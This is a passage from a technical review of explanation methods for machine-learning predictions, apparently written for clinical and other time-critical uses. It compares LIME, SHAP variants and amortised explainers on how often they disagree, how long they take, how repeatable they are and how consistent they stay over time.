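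Replacing the background data with readings from the new cuff lowers $\mu_i$ by five as well. The scores return to normal, but the predictions are still 0.05 too high. The error is now in the average output, which most displays of SHAP scores do not emphasise. Before updating the background data, the hospital should find out whether the patients have changed or only the equipment.

Old background data can help detect changes in the population a model is used on. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions in the training data and in new data. A clear difference suggests that the model is responding to a changed population, even before anyone knows whether the new predictions are right. The tests used synthetic data and surveys, including US census data,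 not hospital records.

LIME also depends on past data, which it uses to set its bins and draw its samples. In the earlier example with bin edges at 80, 95 and 110, a heart rate of 96 had a positive score. If newer data moved the middle edge to 97, the same patient would fall into the bin from 80 to 97, where no heart rate exceeds 100, and the score would become negative.

### Why LIME and SHAP disagree

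LIME and SHAP can rank features differently even when both are free of sampling error and describe the model correctly. Suppose a linear model adds 0.10 to the risk for each standard deviation of heart rate and 0.05 for each standard deviation of lactate. A patient's heart rate is 0.2 standard deviations above average, and their lactate is 2 standard deviations above. LIME, run on standardized values without binning, reports the model's coefficients and so ranks heart rate first. SHAP, with the average patient as its baseline, multiplies each coefficient by the patient's distance from average. This gives 0.02 for heart rate and 0.10 for lactate, so SHAP ranks lactate first.

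| Feature | LIME's coefficient, without bins | SHAP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Lactate | 0.05 | 0.10 |

LIME ranks heart rate first because the prediction is more sensitive to it, while SHAP ranks lactate first because lactate accounts for more of the patient's difference from the average. The first column is useful for predicting how the risk will respond to the next change in heart rate, and the second for explaining why the risk is high today. LIME's default version, which uses bins, also compares the patient with the average and would rank lactate first here. Two published comparisons of LIME with SHAP may therefore differ only because they used different LIME settings.

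Padmanabhan and colleagues add that LIME's scores, unlike SHAP's, have no fixed total, so a reader cannot check whether LIME's explanation leaves something out.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the LIME and SHAP explanations shown to fraud analysts for the same transactions each listed six features, and on average only 41% of the features were the same. SHAP shared 53% with TreeInterpreter, another method for tree-based models. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that LIME and SHAP agreed well on the average importance of features but differed significantly on individual inputs. On income data, for example, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that different versions of SHAP had the same top ten features on a heart-diagnosis dataset,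 while LIME's ranking differed.

Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, which only repeated runs of each method would reveal.

Users of LIME and SHAP often have no good way to resolve disagreements between them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study of 24 data scientists, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Agreement between the methods doesn't guarantee reliable explanations either, because a biased model can make both misleading, as Salih and colleagues warn.

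Faithfulness tests offer some help in choosing between LIME and SHAP if both are meant to describe the same thing. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) tested LIME and KernelSHAP on intensive-care and hospital records, across nine combinations of model and clinical task. KernelSHAP was more faithful than LIME in seven of the nine. It also beat a random ranking of the features in all nine, while LIME did worse than the random ranking in three. But LIME used only 200 perturbed samples per explanation, which is very few for records with many measurements over time, so the result may reflect the small sample more than the method.

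## How long an explanation takes, and what a deadline costs

Users usually choose small samples to save time, because LIME and KernelSHAP query the model for every altered copy of the input.

### Where the time goes

The running time of either method is approximately

$$T\approx\left\lceil\frac{P\,B}{b}\right\rceil t_b+t_{\text{fit}}$$

$P$ is the number of perturbed samples in LIME or coalitions in KernelSHAP. $B$ is the number of reference examples that KernelSHAP combines with each coalition, and is 1 for LIME. The model processes $b$ queries at a time, and each batch takes $t_b$. The brackets round up to a whole number of batches, and $t_{\text{fit}}$ is the time for the final regression.

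Suppose a risk model takes 2 milliseconds per query and accepts only one query at a time. LIME then needs 10 seconds for 5,000 samples, and a deadline of 100 milliseconds leaves time for only 50. With 100 reference patients, KernelSHAP needs 100 queries, or 200 milliseconds, to evaluate a single coalition, which already exceeds the deadline. An explanation based on 2,000 coalitions would take 400 seconds.

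The earlier example of two features with true scores of 0.10 and 0.09 shows how a short deadline affects a ranking. Suppose 50 queries give each score a standard error of 0.02, and the error falls with the square root of the number of queries.

| Deadline | Queries | Standard error | Runs with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 50 | 0.020 | 36% |
| 1 second | 500 | 0.006 | 13% |
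| 10 seconds | 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.02% |

Batching can greatly change these figures because a graphics processor works on many queries at once. If a batch of 500 takes 5 milliseconds, LIME can process its 5,000 samples in 50 milliseconds, which meets the shortest deadline. KernelSHAP can make 10,000 queries in 100 milliseconds, enough for 100 coalitions with 100 reference patients each, or for 1,000 coalitions with 10 each. Going from the first option to the second reduces the error from the choice of coalitions but increases the error from the choice of reference patients.

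*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of batching on a neural network that looks for faults in simulated datacentre equipment. The explanation method was gradient-based and needed 260 gradient computations per explanation. On a Tesla T4 graphics processor, these took 2,626 milliseconds one at a time and 63 milliseconds in batches. LIME and KernelSHAP should benefit similarly, because their queries don't depend on one another. But batching doesn't help if a hospital's software accepts only one patient record at a time.

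The final regression takes time roughly proportional to $PM^2$, where $M$ is the number of features. This is usually a small part of the total time, but it matters more when the model is fast and the input is large. With 160 features, the regression takes about 128 million arithmetic steps for LIME's 5,000 samples, compared with 2.6 million for 100 coalitions in KernelSHAP.

### Measured times, and why the slowest runs matter

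Rajkumar and colleagues also timed LIME and KernelSHAP on the T4. Their network reads 20 successive measurements from each of eight sensors, so each explanation contains 160 scores. KernelSHAP used 100 coalitions and 30 reference examples, while LIME used its software's default number of samples. The table gives the times in milliseconds, excluding each method's setup time.

| Method | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
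|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31 | 30 | 35 | 42 |
| LIME | 283 | 252 | 558 | 668 |

KernelSHAP's 31-millisecond explanation is very rough, because a hundred coalitions are too few to determine 160 scores by ordinary least squares. These figures therefore don't show that KernelSHAP is generally faster. LIME took longer, with no clear benefit. When Rajkumar and colleagues masked the inputs that each method ranked highest, the network's anomaly score fell by an average of 0.085 for KernelSHAP and 0.044 for LIME, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

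A deadline applies to every explanation, so the slowest runs matter more than the mean. LIME's mean time would meet a 300-millisecond deadline, but about one run in 20 took 558 milliseconds or more. If a new reading arrives every 300 milliseconds, a slow run also delays the explanation of the next reading. Runs may be slower when several patients deteriorate at once, because the same computer has to explain all their alarms.

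KernelSHAP's running time is easier to plan for in this test, because its 99th percentile is 1.4 times its mean, compared with 2.4 times for LIME. Both percentiles are rough estimates, because each method was run only 50 times (five times on each of ten inputs), so the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the slowest one or two runs.

Methods that keep sampling until the explanation is stable, such as S-LIME, make the slowest runs even slower. With a strict deadline, it is safer to stop KernelSHAP when time runs out and show the standard errors at that point.

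### TreeSHAP's cost depends on the trees

TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but it can still miss a deadline. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) timed it on an Intel Core 7 240H processor, using three models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features. The last column of the table gives the average Jaccard index for the top five features when the input changes slightly.

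| Model | One explanation alone | Per explanation, in a batch of 5,000 | Top-five agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 1.3 ms | 1.1 ms | 0.87 |
| XGBoost, 300 trees | 3.3 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.78 |
| Random forest, 150 trees | 126 ms | 140 ms | 0.89 |

The forest has half as many trees as XGBoost, but one explanation takes 38 times as long. Its trees can be 20 levels deep, compared with eight for XGBoost, and TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Prediction speed is a poor guide to explanation time. The forest classified 5,000 cases in 25 milliseconds, but explaining them took almost 12 minutes.

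A developer with a deadline of 100 milliseconds could choose XGBoost without losing much accuracy. On test data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, XGBoost scored 0.984 and the forest 0.983 on F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. However, the forest raised only half as many false alarms.

However, XGBoost's explanations were less robust. Tolay made small changes to nine continuous measurements and kept only the altered inputs that left the predicted class the same and moved the predicted probability by at most 0.05. The typical pair of XGBoost explanations shared four of the top five features, compared with all five for each of the other models.

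The 0.3 milliseconds for XGBoost applies to a backlog of cases. A monitor that delivers one reading per second would take 83 minutes to collect a batch of 5,000, so the relevant figure at the bedside is the 3.3 milliseconds for a single explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP can batch the queries for one explanation without this delay, because those queries are all available at once.

### Scoring groups of inputs

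Another way to save time is to calculate fewer scores. Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) did this in *ShaTS* for a model that detects attacks on a water-treatment plant. They limited each explanation to one second because the plant's sensors report once per second.

The model reads ten seconds of data with 69 values per second, or 690 inputs. The usual approach is to compute 690 scores with KernelSHAP and then add up the scores for each sensor or other device. ShaTS groups the inputs by device first. All ten seconds of data from one device enter or leave a coalition together, so ShaTS computes only 44 scores.

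On a workstation with an Intel i7-14700K processor and an RTX 4080 graphics card, ShaTS took almost the same time whether the model read 2 seconds of data or 60. KernelSHAP exceeded the one-second limit as the amount of data grew. It also ran out of memory in the largest test, which required 2.56 million queries (8,000 coalitions times 320 reference examples). The published times are averages over 100 explanations, so they don't show whether the slowest explanations met the limit.

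ShaTS ranked the attacked device first in 14 of the 21 attacks that the model detected, compared with 6 for KernelSHAP. When Franco de la Peña and colleagues grouped the inputs by the plant's six processing stages, ShaTS identified the right stage in 19 cases and KernelSHAP in 8. Sampling error may account for part of the gap, because KernelSHAP estimated 690 scores from 3,428 coalitions. The test also doesn't directly measure faithfulness, since a model can detect an attack on one device from the readings of another. The study did not compare repeated runs.

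Grouping features can reduce or eliminate the sampling error. Six groups have only 64 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. Putting systolic and diastolic blood pressure in one group also prevents impossible combinations of the two. The explanation is less detailed, however. A doctor would learn that blood pressure raised the risk, but not which of the two values did so or when.

### Amortised explainers

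An amortised explainer is a model, usually a neural network, trained to output the scores directly, so most of the computation is done before anyone asks for an explanation. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains such a model in four steps.

1. It picks a case from the training data and draws a random coalition.
2. It finds the output $v(S)$ for that coalition, as KernelSHAP would.
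3. The explainer network proposes a score for every feature, and FastSHAP adds up the scores of the features in the coalition.
4. It compares this sum with the actual change in output and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference.

Over many cases and coalitions, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

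where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $v_x(\varnothing)$ is the output when all features are absent. FastSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights and makes the scores add up to the right total.

For the patient with a heart rate of 101 and a lactate of 3, the two scores must add up to 0.6. Keeping either value alone does not change the model's output. If the network assigns 0.1 to heart rate and 0.5 to lactate, the squared errors for these two coalitions are 0.01 and 0.25, a total of 0.26. Assigning 0.3 to each lowers the total to 0.18, the smallest possible, so training moves the network towards the correct Shapley values even though they are not in its training data. KernelSHAP solves this problem from scratch for every patient, while FastSHAP solves it once for all patients by training the network, which then produces each new explanation in a single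 pass.

More recent methods build the explanation into the predicting model. ViaSHAP (2025) trains a model to output one score per feature and uses the sum of the scores as the prediction. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) extends the idea to ShapPFN, a network that learns from 256,000 synthetic datasets and can then predict outcomes for a new table without further training. During training, ShapPFN is penalized whenever the scores for a coalition of features don't add up to the model's output for that coalition.

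Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN with KernelSHAP on 14 datasets. KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average and ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds, and their scores agreed closely ($R^2$ = 0.963). Each time covers 50 explanations with 150 reference examples, so KernelSHAP averaged about 12 seconds per explanation. Two slow datasets account for most of that average. KernelSHAP needed 4,016 seconds for one of them, but under 8 seconds for each of five others. The geometric mean speed-up, which is less sensitive to extremes, was 1,364-fold.

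The comparison includes only datasets with few features because KernelSHAP was too slow for the rest, so the agreement is unknown for inputs with many features, where a fast method would be most useful. The Shapley penalty did not reduce accuracy relative to a similar network without explanations, although a leading model of the same type was more accurate than either network.

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, did something similar for images. They ran KernelSHAP on 1.28 million photographs, then trained an image classifier to reproduce those explanations as well as classify the photographs. They trained a second copy without explanations and subtracted its parameters from those of the first. Adding this difference to the parameters of ten other classifiers,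 for subjects such as traffic signs and satellite images, let them produce explanations of their predictions. The ten classifiers' mean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.6%.

Prediction and explanation together take about 0.39 milliseconds per image on an RTX 6000 Ada graphics processor, while KernelSHAP with 500 coalitions takes 257 milliseconds. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is an average over batches, measured on a classifier with the same architecture, whereas KernelSHAP processed one image at a time.

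The preparation took about 100 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Yoshikawa and colleagues calculate that the computing time saved exceeds this after 1.41 million explanations. A system that explains 30 camera frames per second would reach that number in 13 hours, but a hospital that explains 1,000 predictions a day would need almost four years. The hospital would therefore use an amortised explainer to meet a short deadline rather than to reduce its total computing time.

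Training can also average out sampling error. Two KernelSHAP runs with 500 coalitions typically shared only three or four of their top ten image patches, out of 49. Two random selections would share about two. The trained classifiers shared four or five patches with a KernelSHAP run, more than a second KernelSHAP run typically did.

### What repeatable output does not guarantee

An amortised explainer gives the same scores every time it receives the same input, but as with a fixed random seed, this stability doesn't measure the size of the error. ShapPFN's $R^2$ of 0.963 implies a typical error of $\sqrt{0.037}$, or 19% of the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the error is about 0.02, enough to reverse the order of two features with scores of 0.10 and 0.09.

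Scores can add up to the prediction and still be wrong. Sena and Azevedo trained a version of ShapPFN without the Shapley penalty. Its scores still added up by design, but the $R^2$ between them and KernelSHAP's scores was only 0.179.

An explainer can do well in some tests by learning what explanations usually look like. Yoshikawa and colleagues repeated their training with the explanations shuffled, so that each photograph came with another photograph's explanation. The resulting explainer still achieved 96% of the original improvement in rank correlation with KernelSHAP, but only 57% of the improvement in identifying the most important patch. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from general patterns, perhaps a tendency to rank patches near the centre of the picture highly.

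Amortised explainers are particularly risky on unfamiliar inputs, because they extrapolate from past cases and their output looks the same whether or not the extrapolation is any good. KernelSHAP queries the model about the actual patient, so it can describe what the model does even if the patient is unlike any in the training data. If a hospital trains an amortised explainer on adults and then uses it for children, doctors would see plausible, repeatable scores with no warning that they might be wrong. A separate explainer also becomes out of date when the hospital retrains the predicting model, because it still describes the old one.

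Results on how well these explainers generalise are mixed. ShapPFN was trained only on synthetic datasets with two to five features, but it reached an $R^2$ of 0.919 on real liver-patient data with ten features. In the image study, classifiers trained with explanations for their own type of image matched KernelSHAP's top patch 25% of the time, compared with 13% for classifiers whose ability to explain came from ordinary photographs.

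Explanations can also do well on average but fail for certain classes. On a balanced selection of satellite images, the transferred explanations identified influential patches better than random scores did. On another selection, with only two of the ten land types, they did worse than random on all four measures of faithfulness.

A hospital could monitor an amortised explainer by running KernelSHAP in the background on a small share of cases, including the most unusual ones. A quicker check is to replace a few of the patient's values and see whether the model's output changes as the scores imply. At 2 milliseconds per query, ten such queries would take 20 milliseconds, but they would detect only large errors.

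### Explaining fewer predictions, or explaining them later

Explaining only the alarms reduces the total work, but each explanation takes as long as before. Tolay tested this policy on data in which half the cases were attacks. The policy reduced the work by about 51%, but the attacks that the model missed received no explanation because they raised no alarm.

Tolay then lowered the threshold for an explanation without changing the threshold for an alarm. With XGBoost, explaining every case with a predicted attack probability above 0.65% covered 95% of the missed attacks and still saved 23% of the work. The saving shrank to 2.6% on data where 95% of cases were attacks. Explaining only uncertain predictions, with probabilities between 40% and 60%, saved more than 99.5% of the work but covered almost none of the attacks.

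The saving should be much larger in a hospital where few predictions raise an alarm. If 2% do, explaining only those avoids 98% of the work. But patients wrongly classified as safe would get no explanation, even though one might have revealed a faulty reading or a missing test.

Reusing an earlier explanation works best when little changes between predictions. Rajkumar and colleagues' system computes a new explanation when the anomaly score departs from its recent average, when the inputs change abruptly, or when the old explanation has been on display for 60 steps. In a test with 101 predictions, it computed 17 new explanations, which cut the average time from 63 to 10 milliseconds. Each new explanation still took about 57 milliseconds, so it would miss a 50-millisecond deadline.

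The reused explanations also describe an earlier moment. In simulated temperature data with one reading every ten seconds, the first new explanation came an average of 34 seconds after a fault began, and one of the 13 faults got no new explanation. The system labels old explanations as old, so an engineer can see that they don't describe the latest change. All these tests used the gradient-based method, but the same rules could determine when to run LIME or KernelSHAP.

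Explaining a prediction afterwards removes the deadline. The hospital or car manufacturer would need to save the exact input, the model version, the background data and the settings. An investigator could then use far more samples, repeat the run with different seeds and test neighbouring inputs. This is useful for audits and accident investigations, but it can't help a doctor or driver who has to decide immediately.

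Someone may have to choose which predictions to explain, because explaining all of them can take too long. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames in an hour. At 10 seconds per explanation, explaining them all would take 300 hours. Tolay estimates that TreeSHAP would need about 120 hours to explain the random forest's predictions for all 3.1 million cases in the full test set, but only 15 minutes for XGBoost's.

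## Explaining predictions that are updated over time

A patient monitor or a car's camera produces a stream of predictions, so users see one explanation after another. Two successive explanations can each look reasonable but give different reasons for predictions made in almost the same situation.

### What changes when the input is a sequence

Models that update their predictions over time usually take a window of recent measurements as input. If the window covers 24 hourly readings, the windows at 10:00 and 11:00 share 23 of them, which suggests similar explanations. But each shared reading is one place further back in the 11:00 window. Suppose that at both times SHAP gives the latest reading a score of 0.5 and all the others zero. The two explanations are identical if we match readings by their age, but if we match them by clock time, the score of the 10:00 reading drops from 0.5 to zero.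 Any measurement of temporal consistency therefore depends on how readings are matched.

The number of features also grows quickly, because each variable counts once per time step. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) used 231 variables at five-minute intervals over a week, which gives 465,696 inputs per patient. Individual scores become tiny when they are spread over so many inputs. For example, a heart-rate score of 0.3 spread evenly over 60 readings is 0.005 per reading, a quarter of the standard error of 0.02 in the earlier sampling example.

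Successive readings are strongly correlated, so replacing just one of them creates unrealistic data. If a patient's heart rate is steady at 101 and SHAP replaces one reading with 80, the model's input contains a sudden dip that never happened.

Finally, hospitals measure different things at different intervals. If software carries a 6:00 lactate result forward every hour until noon, the model receives seven copies of one measurement, and SHAP divides the credit among them. Anokhina and colleagues instead sort the measurements into time bins, average each bin, and give a feature a score of zero in any bin where nobody measured it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) uses a mask that marks which time steps exist for each patient. Its model predicts every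 day whether an intensive-care patient has a drug-resistant infection, and its method explains each prediction using only the data up to that day.

### What to treat as one feature

SHAP becomes manageable for sequences when it treats many inputs as one feature. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks, which carry a summary of past events forward to the next prediction. Explaining only the current event would attribute the whole prediction to it, even if the model relied on that summary. TimeSHAP can score whole events (every variable at one time step), whole variables (every time step of one variable), or single cells (one variable at one time step). It replaces events that are absent from a coalition with average values from the training data.

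Long sequences still have too many events, so TimeSHAP merges the older ones. It first splits the sequence into the latest event and everything before it. With only two parts, there are four coalitions, and the older part's exact Shapley value is

$$\phi_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all})-v(\text{recent})\bigr]$$

If the size of this value is below a chosen tolerance, TimeSHAP treats the older part as a single feature. Otherwise, it moves the split back by one event and repeats the check.

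Bento and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sequences of bank account activity that a model had flagged as fraud. They used up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation, which is enough to include every coalition for sequences of up to about 15 events. The last row of the table gives the standard deviation of the scores over ten runs, divided by their mean.

| | No merging | Tolerance 0.025 | Tolerance 0.05 |
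|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of events to score | 138.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10% | 58% | 79% |
| Relative standard deviation | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Merging made the scores more repeatable, but they still varied considerably. Merging can also hide important events. If one old event raises the risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, their combined score may be close to zero, so TimeSHAP will merge them.

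*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) combines variables as well as time steps. It first uses the training data to group variables that depend on each other. Then, for each sequence it explains, it cuts each group's timeline wherever the distribution of the readings shifts. Each group within each segment counts as one feature, which reduced the number of features by 96.9% on average.

Kim and Park tested faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring inputs first and measuring how much the model's error grew. GroupSegment-SHAP scored highest on all four of their datasets. On electrocardiograms, for example, it scored 0.171, compared with 0.132 for the next best method and 0.098 for TimeSHAP. Its scores also stayed similar across ten sets of background data, in a test with one case per dataset. Kim and Park did not test whether explanations stayed similar from one time step to the next.

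It is less clear that segment boundaries need to follow the data. *GroupSegment-SHAP* reports a faithfulness score of 25.9 on power-system data. Using the same number of fixed segments lowered the score only to 23.3, while removing the variable groups lowered it to 18.2. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a sequence in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal-length segments usually did as well as or better than the alternatives. *ShapeX* (2025) suggests a possible reason, which is that a statistical change in the data may be unrelated to what determines the model's classification.

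Another advantage of segments tied to the clock, such as 10:00 to 10:15, is that their boundaries stay the same when predictions are updated. If the method instead draws new boundaries for every window, one new reading can move a boundary and change the scores on both sides of it.

How software displays a segment's score also affects the explanation. If a segment of 15 readings has a score of 0.3, giving each reading 0.3 makes the total 4.5. Papadeas and colleagues divide the score by the segment's length, so each reading gets 0.02 and the total stays at 0.3. This improved the explanations' evaluation scores in most of their tests.

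*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) first scores each variable's entire history as one feature, then repeatedly halves the time intervals of the important variables. This took 41–80% less computing time than WindowSHAP, which scores windows of neighbouring readings. However, Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that the first step may discard a variable that matters only briefly. A sudden deterioration could show up in such a variable.

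### Explanations five minutes apart in critical care

Yadav and Subbian examined how explanations change between consecutive predictions in intensive care. They used HiRID, a dataset with measurements every five minutes, and a neural network that predicts whether a patient will develop circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. Circulatory failure is defined as a lactate above 2 millimoles per litre, together with either low blood pressure or a drug that supports the circulation. The network is a small transformer that bases each prediction only on current and past readings. It distinguished well between patients who would and would not develop circulatory failure, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

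The researchers chose two patients who had complete data for seven days and more than one period of circulatory failure. For methods that explain each prediction separately, they took two consecutive time steps during a failure and compared the attribution maps, which show a score for every variable at every time step. For the other methods, they examined one map of the whole stay. They judged all the maps by eye.

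The table groups the 14 methods by the access they need and lists the main problems that Yadav and Subbian reported.

| Methods | Access to the model | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepLiftSHAP, Integrated Gradients, Sequential Integrated Gradients | Gradients or internal activations | Maps differed after five minutes; earlier readings got almost no credit |
| Occlusion, augmented occlusion, feature ablation, feature permutation | Queries only | Maps differed after five minutes; some looked like random noise or gave credit to later readings |
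| Temporal Integrated Gradients | Gradients | One or two variables got most of the credit, at a nearly constant level |
| FIT | Queries, plus a model that generates replacement values | Scores changed abruptly |
| RETAIN | None, because it is itself a predictive model with built-in weights | Scores covered a narrow range and rose only after failure began |
| DynaMask | Gradients, to fit the mask | Blurs or averages only nearby readings, so it captures long-range patterns less well |
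| ExtremalMask | Gradients, to fit the mask | None reported |

Only FIT and the four methods in the second row are model-agnostic in the sense that they need only the model's outputs. Yadav and Subbian also describe DynaMask and ExtremalMask as model-agnostic. These two work with many types of neural network, but they normally need gradients, so they can't explain a model when only its outputs are available. The study did not include LIME, KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP.

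Yadav and Subbian argue that a patient already in circulatory failure should not change much in five minutes, so the maps should not change much either. They also point out that producing a separate map for every prediction leaves the user with thousands of maps and no established way to combine them.

The comparison does not show how much of the change was unjustified. Yadav and Subbian did not report how far the prediction moved between the two time steps, or how much the maps varied between repeated runs. GradientSHAP and feature permutation both involve random steps, so their maps could differ even for identical data. Part of the change may also come from matching readings by clock time, because a method that always assigns most of the importance to the latest reading would highlight a new column of the map every five minutes.

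The importance assigned to later readings is puzzling, because changing a later reading cannot change an earlier output in a model that uses no future readings. Either the methods combined outputs from several time steps, or information from later readings leaked into earlier ones.

Yadav and Subbian propose learning a mask that hides as much of the data as possible without changing the predictions. The parts that must stay visible are the important ones. DynaMask replaces the hidden parts with blurred or averaged values and penalises masks that change abruptly over time. ExtremalMask also learns what to replace the hidden parts with. Both gave smoother maps for the two patients, with scores that rose as failure approached.

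That is weak evidence that the masks are better explanations. DynaMask's maps are smooth partly because of the penalty, and the study did not test whether they were faithful to the model. The masks also covered the entire stay, so a high score for a reading at 9:00 may reflect its effect on predictions made hours later. At the bedside, the software would have to fit a new mask whenever a reading arrived, and successive masks might disagree as much as the other methods' maps did. Yadav and Subbian present their work as help for developers, not a tool for bedside decisions.

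### Does the model ignore earlier readings?

Many of these maps attributed the prediction almost entirely to the latest reading. This could mean that the model ignores the patient's history, or that the explanation method hides how the model uses it. Two studies from 2026 interpret the pattern differently.

Albouq and Aslam (2026), in *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on three days of data to predict the next day's SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. They explained 50 predictions with KernelSHAP, which attributed nearly all the credit to the latest day, a little to the day before, and almost none to the first day. They concluded that the network had learned to ignore the earlier days.

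Other results in the study are consistent with this. Using today's score as the prediction for tomorrow explained 70.7% of the variation in the test data, while the network explained 71.5%. The network also detected only 19 of 733 deteriorations of at least two points, as one would expect if it mostly repeated the current score. The network's design doesn't force it to do this. Its last layers average the outputs for the three days, and the first day's data can influence all three outputs, while the latest day's data can influence only one.

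Anokhina and colleagues warn that marginal SHAP, which replaces absent values without regard to the values that remain, can itself overstate the importance of the last time step. They explained the predictions of a survival model, Dynamic-DeepHit, for 62 patients with liver disease. Marginal SHAP attributed the predictions entirely to the last time step, while their conditional version attributed more to earlier visits.

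A small example shows how either interpretation could be right. Suppose a patient's lactate was two standard deviations above average yesterday and is the same today, and the correlation between lactate on consecutive days is 0.9. The table compares three models of the extra risk. Marginal SHAP uses an average patient as the reference.

| Model | Marginal scores (yesterday, today) | Conditional scores (yesterday, today) |
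|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × today's value | 0, 0.20 | 0.09, 0.11 |
| 0.1 × the average of both days | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| 0.1 × the average if the days differ by less than 1, otherwise 0.1 × today's value | 0, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10 |

The third model uses both days' values for almost every real patient, because lactate rarely changes by more than one standard deviation overnight. But marginal SHAP combines the patient's 2 with the reference patient's 0, and the model ignores yesterday's value when it is given this unrealistic jump. Its marginal SHAP explanation therefore looks just like the first model's. Conditional SHAP has the opposite problem of crediting an input the model never uses, as it did with heart rate in the earlier example. It gives yesterday's value almost half the credit in the first model.

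The evidence that marginal SHAP misrepresented Dynamic-DeepHit is weak. That model feeds the last measurement directly into its final layers, so it may really depend heavily on it. It is also the model for which conditional SHAP doubled the error on synthetic data, even though Anokhina and colleagues had used the conditional definition for the correct scores.

Marginal replacement doesn't always favour the latest reading. In Bento and colleagues' fraud data, the latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average, but for one account the latest event contributed 0.001 and an event four steps earlier contributed 0.48. Nguyen and Guilloux, who also used marginal sampling, found that one model relied on both early and recent data in a simulation, whereas Dynamic-DeepHit relied more on recent data.

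A direct test would keep the latest day unchanged and replace the earlier days with realistic alternatives from other patients whose latest day was similar. In the example, changing yesterday's lactate from 2 to 1.2 leaves the first model's output at 0.20 but lowers the other two models' outputs to 0.16. Albouq and Aslam's conclusion would be right if such changes barely affected their network's output. A clear effect would mean that marginal SHAP had hidden the network's use of the earlier days.

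Retraining the network on the latest day alone would test whether the earlier days add useful information, but not whether the original network uses them. The original network might still be using them even if the retrained one were equally accurate.

### Measuring consistency in video

Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, put numbers on changes between video frames. Their models outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound videos. They explained the models with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heat map for a chosen layer of the network, and did not test LIME or SHAP. Their main measure is the average correlation between consecutive heat maps $H_t$ over $T$ frames:

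$$C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{corr}(H_t,H_{t+1})$$

They also measured how far the centre of the heat map moved between frames, how much the hottest 20% of the image overlapped from one frame to the next, and what share of the heat lay inside the ventricle. The last measure does not track change over time.

The table gives the average correlation for 2,552 test videos. The first three rows describe a model that combines five frames, and the last row describes a model that processes one frame at a time.

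| Layer explained | Adjacent frames | Every tenth frame |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model combines the frames | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Just after it combines them | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Near the output | 0.997 | 0.92 |
| Near the output, one-frame model | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The same model looks either very inconsistent or almost perfectly consistent, depending on the layer. Noh and Chan point out that they cannot tell from their measures whether the inner layers' heat maps are unstable or correctly follow a changing computation.

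LIME and SHAP explain only the output, so users don't have to choose a layer, but the same measures would be just as ambiguous for them. A heat map that never moved would have a correlation of 1 even while the heart contracted. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the scores, so it wouldn't detect a change that doubled all of them. LIME has a further problem if it divides every frame into new patches, because the scores then belong to different regions and one can compare them only pixel by pixel.

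### Testing whether a change is justified

A better test compares the change in the explanation between time steps with both its variation across repeated runs on the same input and the change in the prediction. The test needs the same model, background data, segments and settings at both time steps.

The first step is to explain each moment several times with different random seeds. Let $\phi_t^{(r)}$ be the scores at time $t$ in run $r$. The mean squared distances between time steps and between repeated runs are

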